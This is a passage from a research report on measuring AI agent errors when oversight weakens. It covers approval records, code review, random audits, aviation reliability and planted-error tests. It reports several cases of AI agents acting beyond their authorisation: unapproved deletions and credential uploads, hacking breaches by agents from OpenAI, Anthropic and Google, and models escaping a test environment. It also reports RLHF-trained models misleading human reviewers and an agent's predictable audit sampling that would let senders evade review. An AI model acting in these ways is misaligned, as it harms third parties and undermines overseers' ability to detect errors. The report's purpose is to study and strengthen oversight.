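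Participants also seemed to relax very quickly after a visible failure. They fixed a silent error in 12 of 24 tasks when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. If this result held up, it would mean that a single success can undo the effect of a failure.

There are good reasons to doubt this result. The 1 in 11 figure comes from only six people, and the tasks varied widely in difficulty, with participants fixing the silent error 8% of the time in one and 75% in another. The difference remained after adjusting for difficulty, but the simpler comparison showed almost no difference. Participants fixed 38.9% of silent errors that came before a visible failure and 40% of those that came after one.

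The explanation also doesn't account for a figure as low as 9%. If a visible failure makes people briefly more careful, they should then drift back to their usual level of about 39%. Chance has probably exaggerated the effect. Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive and propose larger, longer studies that vary the timing of the warning.

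## Which errors are missing from an AI agent's record?

Few organisations have an expert review an AI agent's work and count the mistakes. Most judge the agent by the records of ordinary work: the actions users approved, the code they merged, the changes they later undid, the complaints and the incidents staff wrote down. An error appears in each of these records only if somebody takes a particular step.

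| Signal | How an error gets in | Errors it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals and refusals | A user recognises a bad action and refuses it | Bad actions that users approved, or that a standing rule allowed without asking |
| Merged code | A reviewer objects before the merge | Defects the reviewer missed, and any defect in code that nobody reviewed |
| Reverted code | Somebody notices a fault, traces it to one change and undoes that change | Faults nobody noticed, and faults somebody repaired with a new change |
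| Complaints | An outsider notices harm and knows whom to tell | Harm its victims can't see or can't trace to the agent |
| Logged incidents | Staff notice an event and think it worth writing down | Events nobody noticed or thought serious |

### Refused actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, introduced the automated checker that later replaced most of Claude Code's approval prompts. To find out how many dangerous actions the checker lets through, Anthropic built a test set of 52 real cases, drawn partly from refusals. In each case, the agent had overreached by trying to help in a way the user had not authorised. In examples from the company's incident log, one agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of code from a shared server, and another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

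The checker missed 17% of the 52 actions, or about nine. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. That interval accounts only for chance, and the way Anthropic found the cases adds a separate uncertainty. The set includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged later, so it leaves out any overreaching action that an employee approved and nobody noticed afterwards.

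The number of cases therefore depends on how alert the employees are. Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of approval prompts in March and 97% in August. If those figures are comparable, refusals fell from 70 to 30 per 1,000 prompts. A set built from refusals would then grow less than half as fast, even if the agent overreached as often as before. Cases are also lost when the checker wrongly allows an action, because no prompt appears for anyone to refuse. Such a miss is found only if somebody notices it later.

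The missing cases may also be harder to catch. In Anthropic's August experiment with planted commands, the checker missed 11% of all dangerous commands but only 4% of those that testers refused. Testing it only on refused commands would have produced a miss rate less than half the real figure. The March set is probably less skewed, because it includes actions that people flagged afterwards, but Anthropic does not say how many of the 52 came from each source.

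In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Sometimes the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session. An approval given without reading can therefore lead the checker to allow a later dangerous action.

### Merged and reverted code

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by pull requests merged per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers there between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of new pull requests as written by AI, and output per active developer had reached 2.09 times its earlier level.

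| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that AI software reviewed | 19% | 84% |

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell by six points. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly. A manager who watched only output, merges and reverts would have concluded that the company had doubled its output without losing quality.

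The merge rate is poor evidence of quality here because, late in the period, the company began letting some changes through after an AI review and an automatic approval. Public projects also merge unread code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written with AI were closed without an explicit review, and that those from contributors with little ownership of the code got the least scrutiny. For code that people wrote without AI, the pattern was reversed.

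This doesn't mean that reviewers approve AI code with little checking because they trust it. At the company, volume tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so review became scarcer for all kinds of code. AI-labelled pull requests were about as likely to get a human review as the same author's other work in the same month, and after the mandate they received about 9% more human comments. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) likewise found that pull requests from four of five agents received more comments than those from humans, although they merged faster. Across 224 organisations, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. But the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific people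 may account for it.

Reverts look like better evidence because they happen after the merge, when a lenient reviewer can't prevent them. If weaker review lets more bad code through, more code should break and be reverted. On that reasoning, flat reverts suggest that quality held steady.

People revert a change only if they notice the defect. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 merged changes are defective, and colleagues soon notice 40 of these and revert 20. The revert rate is 2%. Now suppose weaker review lets through 200 defective changes per 1,000. Because fewer people have read the code, colleagues notice only a fifth of the defects, which is again 40, and again revert 20. The revert rate is still 2%, but the number of unnoticed defects has risen from 60 to 160.

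The two changes would rarely cancel out exactly, but a limit on staff time would have a similar effect. If staff can trace only so many faults in a month, reverts will grow more slowly than merges, and the revert rate will fall whether or not the code improves. In He and colleagues' model, reverts per developer grew 1.4-fold while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold, which would cut the revert rate by about a fifth. Better code and overstretched staff would explain that drop equally well.

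He and colleagues read their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They warn that rising volume dilutes the revert rate, that reverts miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain, and that they cannot rule out some loss of quality. That seems right, because the figures make a large increase in conspicuous failures unlikely but can't show whether unnoticed errors increased.

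He and colleagues also found that bug-fix pull requests grew 2.6-fold per developer, faster than pull requests in general. Developers may have been clearing old bugs or repairing new ones that AI had introduced, but the study had no data from the company's issue tracker to tell which. In the week after an AI-labelled change, its author was more likely to submit a bug fix, but also more likely to submit a new feature, by nearly the same margin. This suggests busy authors more than faulty code, though the study could not check whether a fix touched the same files as the AI-labelled change.

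The improvement in the company's speed figures was also misleading, because it came from sending less code through careful review. At the worst point in 2025, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took more than 66 hours from start to finish. That figure fell in early 2026, but among pull requests on which a person had commented, the equivalent figure was still about 73 hours, up from 63 before the surge.

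### Breaches found months later

Complaints and incident logs depend on somebody noticing the harm. In several break-ins by AI agents in 2026, neither the developer nor the affected organisation noticed at the time.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one agency. It then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), drawing on documents tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed the agency responsible on 10 September, at an address for tip-offs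 from the public, and staff read the message the next day.

The public learned of the hack on 24 September. The government had not detected it on its own, and the prime minister said investigators would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

OpenAI reviewed old runs because of a different breach, which it had announced in July, in which its models escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) begins its account of how the company learned of the Australian case with that incident.

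OpenAI's announcement on 21 July also led Anthropic to review its own hacking tests, according to Kumari's *Anthropic says its AI models breached three companies during security tests*. Among 141,006 runs, Anthropic found six in which Claude had broken into real organisations, three in all. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but the test machines were connected. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor the partner that ran the tests knew this until July.

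The earliest break-ins dated from April. Financial Express' *How Anthropic’s Claude AI ‘gained unauthorised access’ to 3 organisations* reports that Anthropic halted the tests on 23 July, identified the incidents on 24 July and told the organisations on 27 July. NDTV's *Anthropic AI Models Hacked 3 Organisations During Cybersecurity Tests* reports that the organisations had not noticed the break-ins either. Anthropic acknowledged that it could have done more to review its network logs and transcripts.

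Google's case is the least documented. The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare* reports that Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during tests in May. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* adds that the model got in by guessing login details. Neither article explains how Google found out.

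| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 19 June | From April | May |
| Developer's discovery | By 12 August | 24 July | Unclear |
| Notice to the victims | 10 September | 27 July | Unclear |
| Public disclosure | 24 September | 30 July | By late September |
| How the developer found out | Review of old runs | Review of old runs | Unclear |

OpenAI and Anthropic had the evidence in their files for weeks or months. Until they searched those files, a count of known incidents would have included none of these break-ins. Both searches followed a breach that was already known, and without it the others might have gone unnoticed much longer.

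Outside security software did detect one of Anthropic's cases. The model had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software for the Python programming language. PyPI's security software removed the package about an hour later, but fifteen systems had already run it. Anthropic still learned of the case only from its own review.

Six runs in 141,006 is a recorded rate of about 1 in 23,500, which leaves out any break-in the review missed. The rate is also a poor guide to the products people use, because these were hacking tests of models without their usual safeguards. The cases show that serious errors can stay out of a record for months, but nothing in the reports suggests that either company had relaxed its monitoring because earlier tests looked clean.

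### Evidence in the log that nobody uses

A full log doesn't help if nobody acts on it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence of the mistake before the run failed, but in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in only 31% of runs.

An AI model labelled each run once, so these percentages are rough. The sample also leaves out successful runs, in which agents may have used such evidence to correct themselves.

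A log can also list the wrong cause for an error. Wang and colleagues searched the text of 58 failed runs of one system and found that in 26 a content filter had shut down the agent in charge. The surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. The original labellers of these runs mostly blamed one of the other agents. A developer who relied on their labels would have tried to fix an agent that wasn't responsible for the final answer.

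### When approvals become training data

In the loop described so far, the agent stays the same while its record improves. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that a misleading record could also change the agent.

Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and they often judge deployed agents by signals such as how rarely users object. A tired reviewer approves plans that an alert one would question. If developers treat those approvals as evidence of success, training will favour whatever tired reviewers approve, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which make careful review even harder. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever approval stops being a good guide to whether the work is right.

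Approval is a risky training target because, like the refusal rate for permission prompts, it depends on the reviewer as well as the agent. If 10% of outputs are wrong, and a reviewer catches 80% of those and approves everything else, the approval rate is 92%. Halving the number of errors raises it to 96%, and so does making the errors harder to spot, so that the reviewer catches only 40% of them. Training that rewards approval alone rewards both changes equally, and the second may be easier to achieve.

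Mitchell and colleagues describe this loop as a possibility and do not test it. They support some of its steps with other people's research, such as research on users' preference for models that flatter them, but they don't document a developer whose agent got worse in this way. They also point out that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems, which they think weakens human correction. That trend would weaken the loop too, because fewer careless human approvals would reach the training data. Developers can also reward an agent for passing automatic tests, which aren't affected by fatigue, but an agent trained that way could still make silent errors that the tests don't cover.

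An experiment supports one step, that training on approval can lower the detection probability. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on human feedback to answer reading questions and write short programs, then asked people to judge the results under a time limit. After the training, people accepted wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often for the reading questions and 18 points more often for the programs, although the models were no better at the tasks. But the models were older and gave single answers, and the experiment did not test whether long use of an agent makes reviewers careless.

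### Has anyone observed the whole loop?

No published study appears to have traced the whole loop in deployed agents.

He and colleagues come closest, because they measured review and its apparent results in one company for more than two years. Human review fell while reverts stayed flat. But nobody counted the defects that reached the product, so the true error rate is unknown. Managers also had more code than their reviewers could read, and the study gives no sign that they cut review because the revert rate looked good.

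Anthropic's decision to replace most approval prompts doesn't fit the loop well either. The company defended the change partly by showing that people caught few dangerous commands, so it reduced human checks because they seemed weak, regardless of the agent's own record.

Random audits of the same teams' work over several months would supply the missing error rate. To observe the whole loop, researchers would also need to know what managers were looking at when they decided to check less. Company minutes and emails may show this, but outside researchers rarely see them.

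## How many outputs must be audited, and which ones?

A random audit can supply the error rate that ordinary records lack, because it selects outputs by chance. Reviewers who choose for themselves look harder at work they distrust and skip work that looks familiar, so what they find depends on their opinion of the system. If an accounts clerk draws invoices at random, an invoice from a supplier she has stopped checking is as likely to be picked as any other.

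The auditor also needs to know each output's chance of selection. If an output had a 1 in 20 chance, an error in it stands for about 20 errors in the batch. Counting each error as the number it stands for gives a total that is right on average, whatever the checking rate was. This works only if every output has some chance of selection and the auditor examines the ones she draws. If she swaps a tedious case for an easy one, she is again choosing which outputs to check. The total also includes only errors she recognises, so someone has to measure separately how likely she is to recognise an error.

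An automated checker can make an error estimate from a small random sample more precise. Suppose a checker reads all 1,000 invoices and predicts 30 errors. An accountant then examines 100 of them at random and finds two more errors than the checker predicted for those 100. That scales to 20 more errors across all 1,000 invoices, so the estimated total is 50. This estimate is right on average even if the checker is poor, because the random sample corrects for the checker's mistakes, but it varies less from sample to sample when the checker is good.

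Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, compared this method with measuring an AI judge's error rates only once and using them to correct its verdicts on every agent. On a partly simulated test of four agents, the one-time measurement misjudged success rates by up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked all four correctly in 250 attempts. With random audits, the bias stayed below 0.3 points. The size of the gap depends on how they built the test, but they also cite an analysis of real web agents that suggests a cause. Three AI judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest runs, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. Error rates measured on an agent that works in short runs would therefore be wrong for one that works in long runs.

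### What a clean sample supports

Suppose an auditor examines *n* randomly chosen outputs, would notice any error, and finds none. If the true error rate is *e*, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. For an error rate of 5% and 59 checks, this is 4.8%. So 59 clean checks support the claim "below 5%" at 95% confidence, meaning that a system with an error rate of 5% or more would pass this test less than one time in twenty. Setting the chance to 5% and solving for *n* gives

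*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *e*), or roughly 3/*e* when *e* is small.

If the auditor notices only a share *d* of the errors she examines, *e* × *d* takes the place of *e*.

| Claim at 95% confidence | Clean checks needed if the auditor notices every error | Clean checks needed if she notices 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 149 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 748 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 7,488 |

At 40% detection, 299 clean checks therefore support only "below 2.5%".

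The number of checks needed hardly depends on how many outputs the system produces. A company with ten million outputs needs the same 299 checks as a company with ten thousand, so the percentage of outputs audited is a poor guide to what error rate an audit can rule out. For a team with 200 outputs a month, 5% is ten checks, and finding no errors in ten checks supports only the claim that fewer than about a quarter of the outputs are wrong.

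The formula also gives the chance of finding at least one failure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes that auditors question AI researchers about work their agents produced, to find out whether anybody understands it. If 5% of the projects would fail an audit, 45 random audits have a 90% chance of finding a failure, and 90 have a 99% chance. If 25% would fail, 17 audits are enough for a 99% chance. The proposal therefore uses random audits mainly to detect a widespread loss of understanding, and warning signs to find rarer cases.

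A sample with no errors is evidence of a low error rate only if the auditor would also have reported a sample with errors. If a system is wrong 1% of the time, about one in twenty samples of 299 outputs will contain no errors by chance, so a manager who keeps ordering new samples will eventually get an error-free one.

Companies can also run such a test before they let an agent work unsupervised. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a procedure for choosing how strict an automated checker should be when it selects answers to release without review. The organisation randomly assigns pilot tasks to different levels of strictness, and experts judge only the answers that each level would release, which nobody would otherwise review. The organisation then picks the level that releases the most answers while staying within its error limit.

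### Noticing that the error rate has doubled

It takes more checks to notice a change. Suppose a manager knows that an agent's error rate used to be 1% and wants to find out whether it has risen to 2%. He accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching a real doubling. The usual approximation is

*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.842 × √(0.02 × 0.98)) / (0.02 − 0.01)]² ≈ 790,

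where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. In 790 checks, he would expect about 8 errors at the old rate and 16 at the new one, and chance typically moves those counts by 3 or 4. He would raise the alarm at about 13.

At an audit rate of 5%, 790 checks require about 16,000 outputs. A system that produces 10,000 outputs a month produces that many in about seven weeks, but an office that processes 1,000 invoices a month needs sixteen months. If the auditor notices only 40% of errors, the manager needs about 2,000 checks. If he doesn't already know the old rate and has to estimate it the same way, he needs about 1,800 checks from each period. Larger changes take far fewer checks to detect. A rise from 2% to 6%, like the one in the July example, takes only one or two hundred.

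Most managers look at the results before the last check. If they look after every check and stop when the figures seem decisive, they are more likely to mistake a chance result for a real one. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits of 3,000 tasks each and recalculated an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every task. The interval contained the true rate at every look in only 53.5% of the audits. A method designed for repeated looks succeeded in 99.5%, but its intervals were wider. Its guarantee also holds only if the agent stays the same, so an auditor has to start again when the developer updates the model.

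### Checking risky work more often

An auditor who suspects that some outputs are riskier can check those more often, provided that she still picks at random within each group and records the rate for each group. For example, if 1,000 of an agent's 10,000 outputs are high-risk, she can check a larger share of those than of the other 9,000.

| | Low-risk | High-risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
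| Checking rate | 2% | 50% | |
| Outputs checked | 180 | 500 | 680 |
| Errors found | 1 | 20 | 21 |
| Each error found stands for | 50 | 2 | |
| Estimated errors | 50 | 40 | 90 |

The estimated error rate is 90 in 10,000, or 0.9%. Without reweighting, dividing the 21 errors by the 680 checks would give 3.1%, and dividing them by all 10,000 outputs would give a recorded error rate of 0.21%.

The 0.9% estimate is right on average, but more than half of it rests on one low-risk error. If the auditor had not sampled that output, the estimate would have been 0.4%. If she had sampled one more like it, the estimate would have been 1.4%. One error in 180 checks is consistent, at 95% confidence, with 1 to about 275 errors among the 9,000 low-risk outputs. So even if the high-risk estimate were exact, the overall rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 3.2%.

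She could get a steadier estimate from the same 680 checks by using Neyman allocation, which makes the checking rate in each group proportional to √(*p* × (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the group's error rate. On the figures above, high-risk outputs should be checked at 2.6 times the rate of low-risk ones, but this audit checked them at 25 times the rate. Following the rule would mean about 526 low-risk checks and 154 high-risk ones, and the estimate would typically be off by about 32 errors instead of 50. But she would expect to find only 9 errors, compared with the 21 she found. Because the best sample for measuring errors catches fewer of them, a company that wants to do both should probably give each its own budget.

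The rule depends on the error rates that the audit is meant to measure. Ameur and colleagues estimate them from a first wave of random checks, then use the estimates to set checking rates for the remaining outputs. They also set a minimum checking rate for every output, so that a group with no errors in the first wave stays in the audit. In their simulation, varying the rate gained little, because a single rate for all outputs gave an estimate with variance only about 8% above the ideal. A single rate is also easier to explain and apply correctly.

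*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design for a continuous stream of decisions. An auditor examines every output in which the system, or a separate AI checker, has low confidence, and a small random share of the rest. The errors found in the random share, suitably weighted, show how many errors the audit misses, and the method adjusts the confidence threshold to keep the share of errors missed near a target. This works no matter how unreliable the confidence scores are, because the random checks don't depend on them.

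The guarantee is weak when errors are rare. With a random share of 2%, the margin allowed between the missed share and its target is at least 50 divided by the total number of errors. That is one percentage point after 5,000 errors, but 50 points after 100 errors, which guarantees almost nothing. In the paper's two tests on harmful AI responses, 21% and 30% of the items were errors, far more than one would expect from a trusted agent. Gibbs and colleagues also assume that the auditor is always right.

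### Draws that nobody can predict

If people or agents can tell which outputs an auditor will examine, they can take more care over those, and the sample will understate the overall error rate. A sender who wants to avoid review can also keep his request out of the sample.

An AI agent told to draw the audit sample itself may not draw it at random. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports a test in which four models were each told to send about 1% of customer requests to human review, chosen at random. Each request had a long random identifier. In the first batch of 1,008 requests, three of the models sent between zero and four. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, sent 9, close to the 1% target, but mostly picked requests whose identifiers were very low numbers. On a new batch of 1,008, it sent 17 of the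 18 requests with identifiers in the lowest 1% of the range and none of the other 990. Anyone who knew this pattern and could choose an identifier could avoid review.

Judged by its selection rate alone, GPT-6 Sol would have appeared to select at random. The models did worse when told not to use the identifier or any other field, because they then sent nothing for review. When Ezaki and colleagues supplied a random number with each request, all four models followed it almost perfectly, although only 6 of the 1,008 numbers required a review. It is safer for ordinary software outside the agent to make the selection, using numbers that nobody can predict.

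People need less elaborate precautions. In the proposal for comprehension audits, the auditors prepare in secret, then call the researchers to a meeting with too little notice for them to learn the material. An auditor of finished work only has to draw the sample after the work is done.

### Auditing from stored logs

If a company keeps complete logs, auditors can examine a random sample of last month's work without slowing the agent down. By then it is too late to prevent the damage, but they can still measure how often it happens.

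Auditors should usually sample whole runs rather than single actions. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited for an answer for the remaining 81 turns. Only two of its 98 actions changed anything outside the agent, so an auditor who sampled one action at random would probably have seen it waiting for a reply. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the first error typically came 18% of the way through and the visible failure much later, so an auditor who reads only the end of a run could easily miss the cause.

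Errors tend to cluster within a run, so checking 300 actions from ten runs provides much less information than checking 300 independent actions. The same applies to tasks from one software project. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on 40 projects with ten tasks each. They wrongly declared some systems better than others in 18.8% of the simulations when they treated all 400 tasks as independent, compared with 3.5% when they treated each project as one unit.

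A log also contains only situations that have already arisen. If an agent has never handled a refund in a foreign currency, no sample of its past work will show whether it can. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) therefore combines logs with a limited number of tests of situations missing from them.

Some errors don't become visible until long after the agent has finished. Suppose half of an agent's errors appear within a month and the rest within six months. An audit of last month's work will then find half as many errors as an audit of work from last winter, and the agent will seem to have improved. Auditors can avoid this by comparing batches at the same age, for example after three months and again after six. They should also keep undecided cases in the sample and report them separately, because counting them as correct or dropping them can make the agent look better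 than it is. The company has to keep its logs for at least as long as errors take to appear. In August, OpenAI could identify its agent's June break-in at Medicare only because it still had the records.

### How financial auditors sample

Accountants have faced this problem for much longer. *AS 2315*, the US regulator PCAOB's standard for auditors of listed companies, defines sampling as testing fewer than all the items to judge the whole. According to an earlier PCAOB text, an auditor decides how many items to test by considering how many errors, such as unsigned invoices, she could tolerate, how many she expects, and how much risk of a wrong conclusion she accepts.

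Auditors' published tables use the same arithmetic as the clean-sample bound. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, taken from the American accountants' guide to sampling, gives the highest error rate consistent with each sample result. "Overreliance" here means trusting a company's internal checks more than is justified.

| Sample size | No errors found | One error | Two errors |
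|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2.0% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.3% |

An auditor who finds one error in 300 outputs can no longer claim that the error rate is below 1%. To make that claim, the auditor would need a sample of about 500 with only one error.

Auditing standards are looser than this arithmetic because they require each item to have a chance of selection, as the AUASB, the Australian standard-setter, puts it, but not a known chance. An older PCAOB text calls random selection "one means" of getting a representative sample, and auditors may use their judgement instead. A sample chosen by judgement may be good, but nobody can calculate its likely error. There is little reason to accept that weakness when auditing an AI agent, because software can number every output and pick a random sample with almost no effort.

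In a financial audit, someone from outside the company draws the sample, while the people who audit an AI agent often work for the team that deployed it and want a good result. Financial auditors also ideally sample from the entire period under audit, so that a company can't get a good result by being careful for just one month.

### Errors too rare to sample

The rule of 3/*e* is impractical for catastrophic errors because they must be so rare. To support the claim that an agent takes a catastrophic action less than once in a million, an auditor would need about three million clean checks. At ten minutes each, that is 500,000 hours, or a year's work for 250 people. Routine audits are also likely to miss such an action. If an agent takes one catastrophic action in a year and auditors sample 5% of its work, they have a 5% chance of checking that action, and they would do so only after the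 harm was done.

Engineers reached the same conclusion about aircraft software more than thirty years ago. Aviation rules call for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a period of perfect operation proves to somebody who starts with no opinion about a program. If it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours is

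*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000. For an even chance of running for a billion hours, it would first need a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years. Someone with good reasons to trust the program beforehand would need less testing, but most of their confidence would then come from those reasons. In one example, an observer who can test for only 1,000 hours and wants an even chance of a million hours without failure has to believe the program can achieve that almost from the start.

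Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered the more traditional approach of testing until something fails. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, the first failure would appear after about 1.1 million years of testing on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to 114 years.

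Fixing faults during testing doesn't help enough. Littlewood and Strigini give data from the testing of a command-and-control system whose developers repaired each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers find the faults that cause frequent failures early, so the remaining faults are the ones that take longest to find. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and presumably so can an update to an AI model.

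AI agents have one advantage over aircraft software in testing, because a developer can run thousands of copies in simulation, faster than real time. Butler and Finelli describe a similar case, in which a system that receives one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, could be tested to their standard in 16 days. But they warn that somebody must also decide whether each answer is right, which often takes much longer than producing it. Checking is also the slow part of testing an agent. A developer could leave it to an automated checker, but a checker that overlooks one kind of disaster will report millions of clean runs even if some of them ended in that disaster. The simulation must also resemble real use closely enough to contain the rare circumstances in which the agent would fail.

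### What engineers rely on instead

Aviation authorities therefore do not require an estimate of the software's failure rate. Their guidance, as Littlewood and Strigini describe it, concedes that no method of estimating such failure rates deserves enough confidence, and prescribes careful development and documentation instead. Good practice surely helps, but nobody can say how much. If a method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, and there is no other evidence about it, the formula Littlewood and Strigini use gives the eleventh an 11 in 12 chance of success, which is far from one failure in a billion hours.

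Mathematical proof can rule out some failures. But it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong. Proof is even harder to use for an AI agent, because nobody has a formal description of what counts as a good contract summary or a harmless email. Proof is more promising for the ordinary software around the agent, such as the code that decides which files it may open.

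Another approach is to design the system so that its safety doesn't depend on a claim of extreme reliability. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which designers could never assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed better protection had to get it from a separate mechanism.

Suppose random audits of an AI agent support the claim that it attempts a dangerous action less than once in 1,000 tasks, and tests of a separate guard support the claim that it lets through fewer than one such action in 10,000. These claims need about 3,000 and 30,000 trials without a failure, which is feasible if each trial takes little time and effort. If the agent and the guard fail independently, a dangerous action gets through less than once in ten million tasks.

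An agent and its guard probably don't fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini report experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Using several versions together improved reliability, but much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently, partly because some inputs are difficult for everyone. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, people likewise refused a smaller share of the commands that the automated checker missed than of those it blocked. An agent and a guard built on similar AI models could well have even more weaknesses in common.

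A fixed limit avoids much of this problem. If the bank refuses any payment above $10,000, the agent can't make a larger one, however often it tries. Somebody still has to make sure the limit covers every way the agent can pay, and that the agent can't get around it by sending $9,000 fifty times.

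## How can one tell whether reviewers still catch errors?

A random audit finds only the errors the auditor recognises, and a larger sample won't fix that. One can learn how many errors a reviewer misses only if somebody else already knows where some of the errors are.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest warning signs that are easier to track, namely whether people review faster while approving as much as before, or spend no extra time on more complex work. But a reviewer may speed up because she has become more skilled, and a slow reviewer can still look at an error without noticing it.

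### Planted errors

Suppose a manager plants 40 errors in the entries a clerk is about to check, and keeps a list so that he can remove them afterwards. The clerk reports 18 of them, so her detection probability is 18/40, or 45%. In the same batch she reports 9 errors that he didn't plant. If she catches real errors at the same rate, the batch contained 9/0.45 = 20 real errors, and she missed 11.

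These figures are rough. With 40 planted errors, the reviewer's detection probability could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 60%, and luck also affects how many real errors she finds. Given both uncertainties, the batch may have contained roughly 11 to 36 real errors. The manager would need about 380 planted errors to estimate her detection probability to within 5 percentage points.

The calculation also assumes that planted and real errors are equally hard to see. If the clerk catches 45% of the planted errors but only 30% of the real ones, the batch contained 30 real errors, not 20. Planted errors are probably usually easier to see, because a person inventing an error tends to pick one he would notice, such as a misplaced decimal point. Errors that reviewers caught in the past are also probably too easy. Errors that a random audit found in work the clerk had already passed are more realistic,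 but a test of only those would be too hard.

Mitchell and colleagues propose, but don't test, planting errors in the output of AI agents. If a reviewer misses them, her employer could give her a break, move her to other work or retrain her.

### Fictional bombs in real luggage

Most of the practical experience comes from airports, though Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. When the screener presses a button to report a threat, the screen immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, she examines the X-ray again without the added image. Otherwise, somebody inspects the bag itself.

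The images are meant to keep screeners alert as well as to test them. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets help people find rare real ones. Students looked for a letter T among L shapes, and one display in ten contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 displays that all contained a T, and showed the students where it was after each answer, they found more of the T's in the ordinary displays, with hardly any false alarms.

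However, the benefit was limited to the kind of target planted. In another experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When all the planted targets were T's, students got better at finding T's but not O's. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen planted most often, which may explain the result.

If the same holds for reviewers of AI agents, planting wrong sums will help a clerk find wrong sums but not payments to invented suppliers. Her score on the planted errors would then overstate how well she detects those payments. Finding a letter is far simpler than checking an invoice, and Becker and colleagues leave open how far their result extends to real work.

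They also cite research that found higher detection at airports using threat images than at airports without them. This is encouraging, but airports that adopted the system early may also have had better training or equipment. US performance data are classified, so outsiders can't easily check this.

### Do the scores mean anything?

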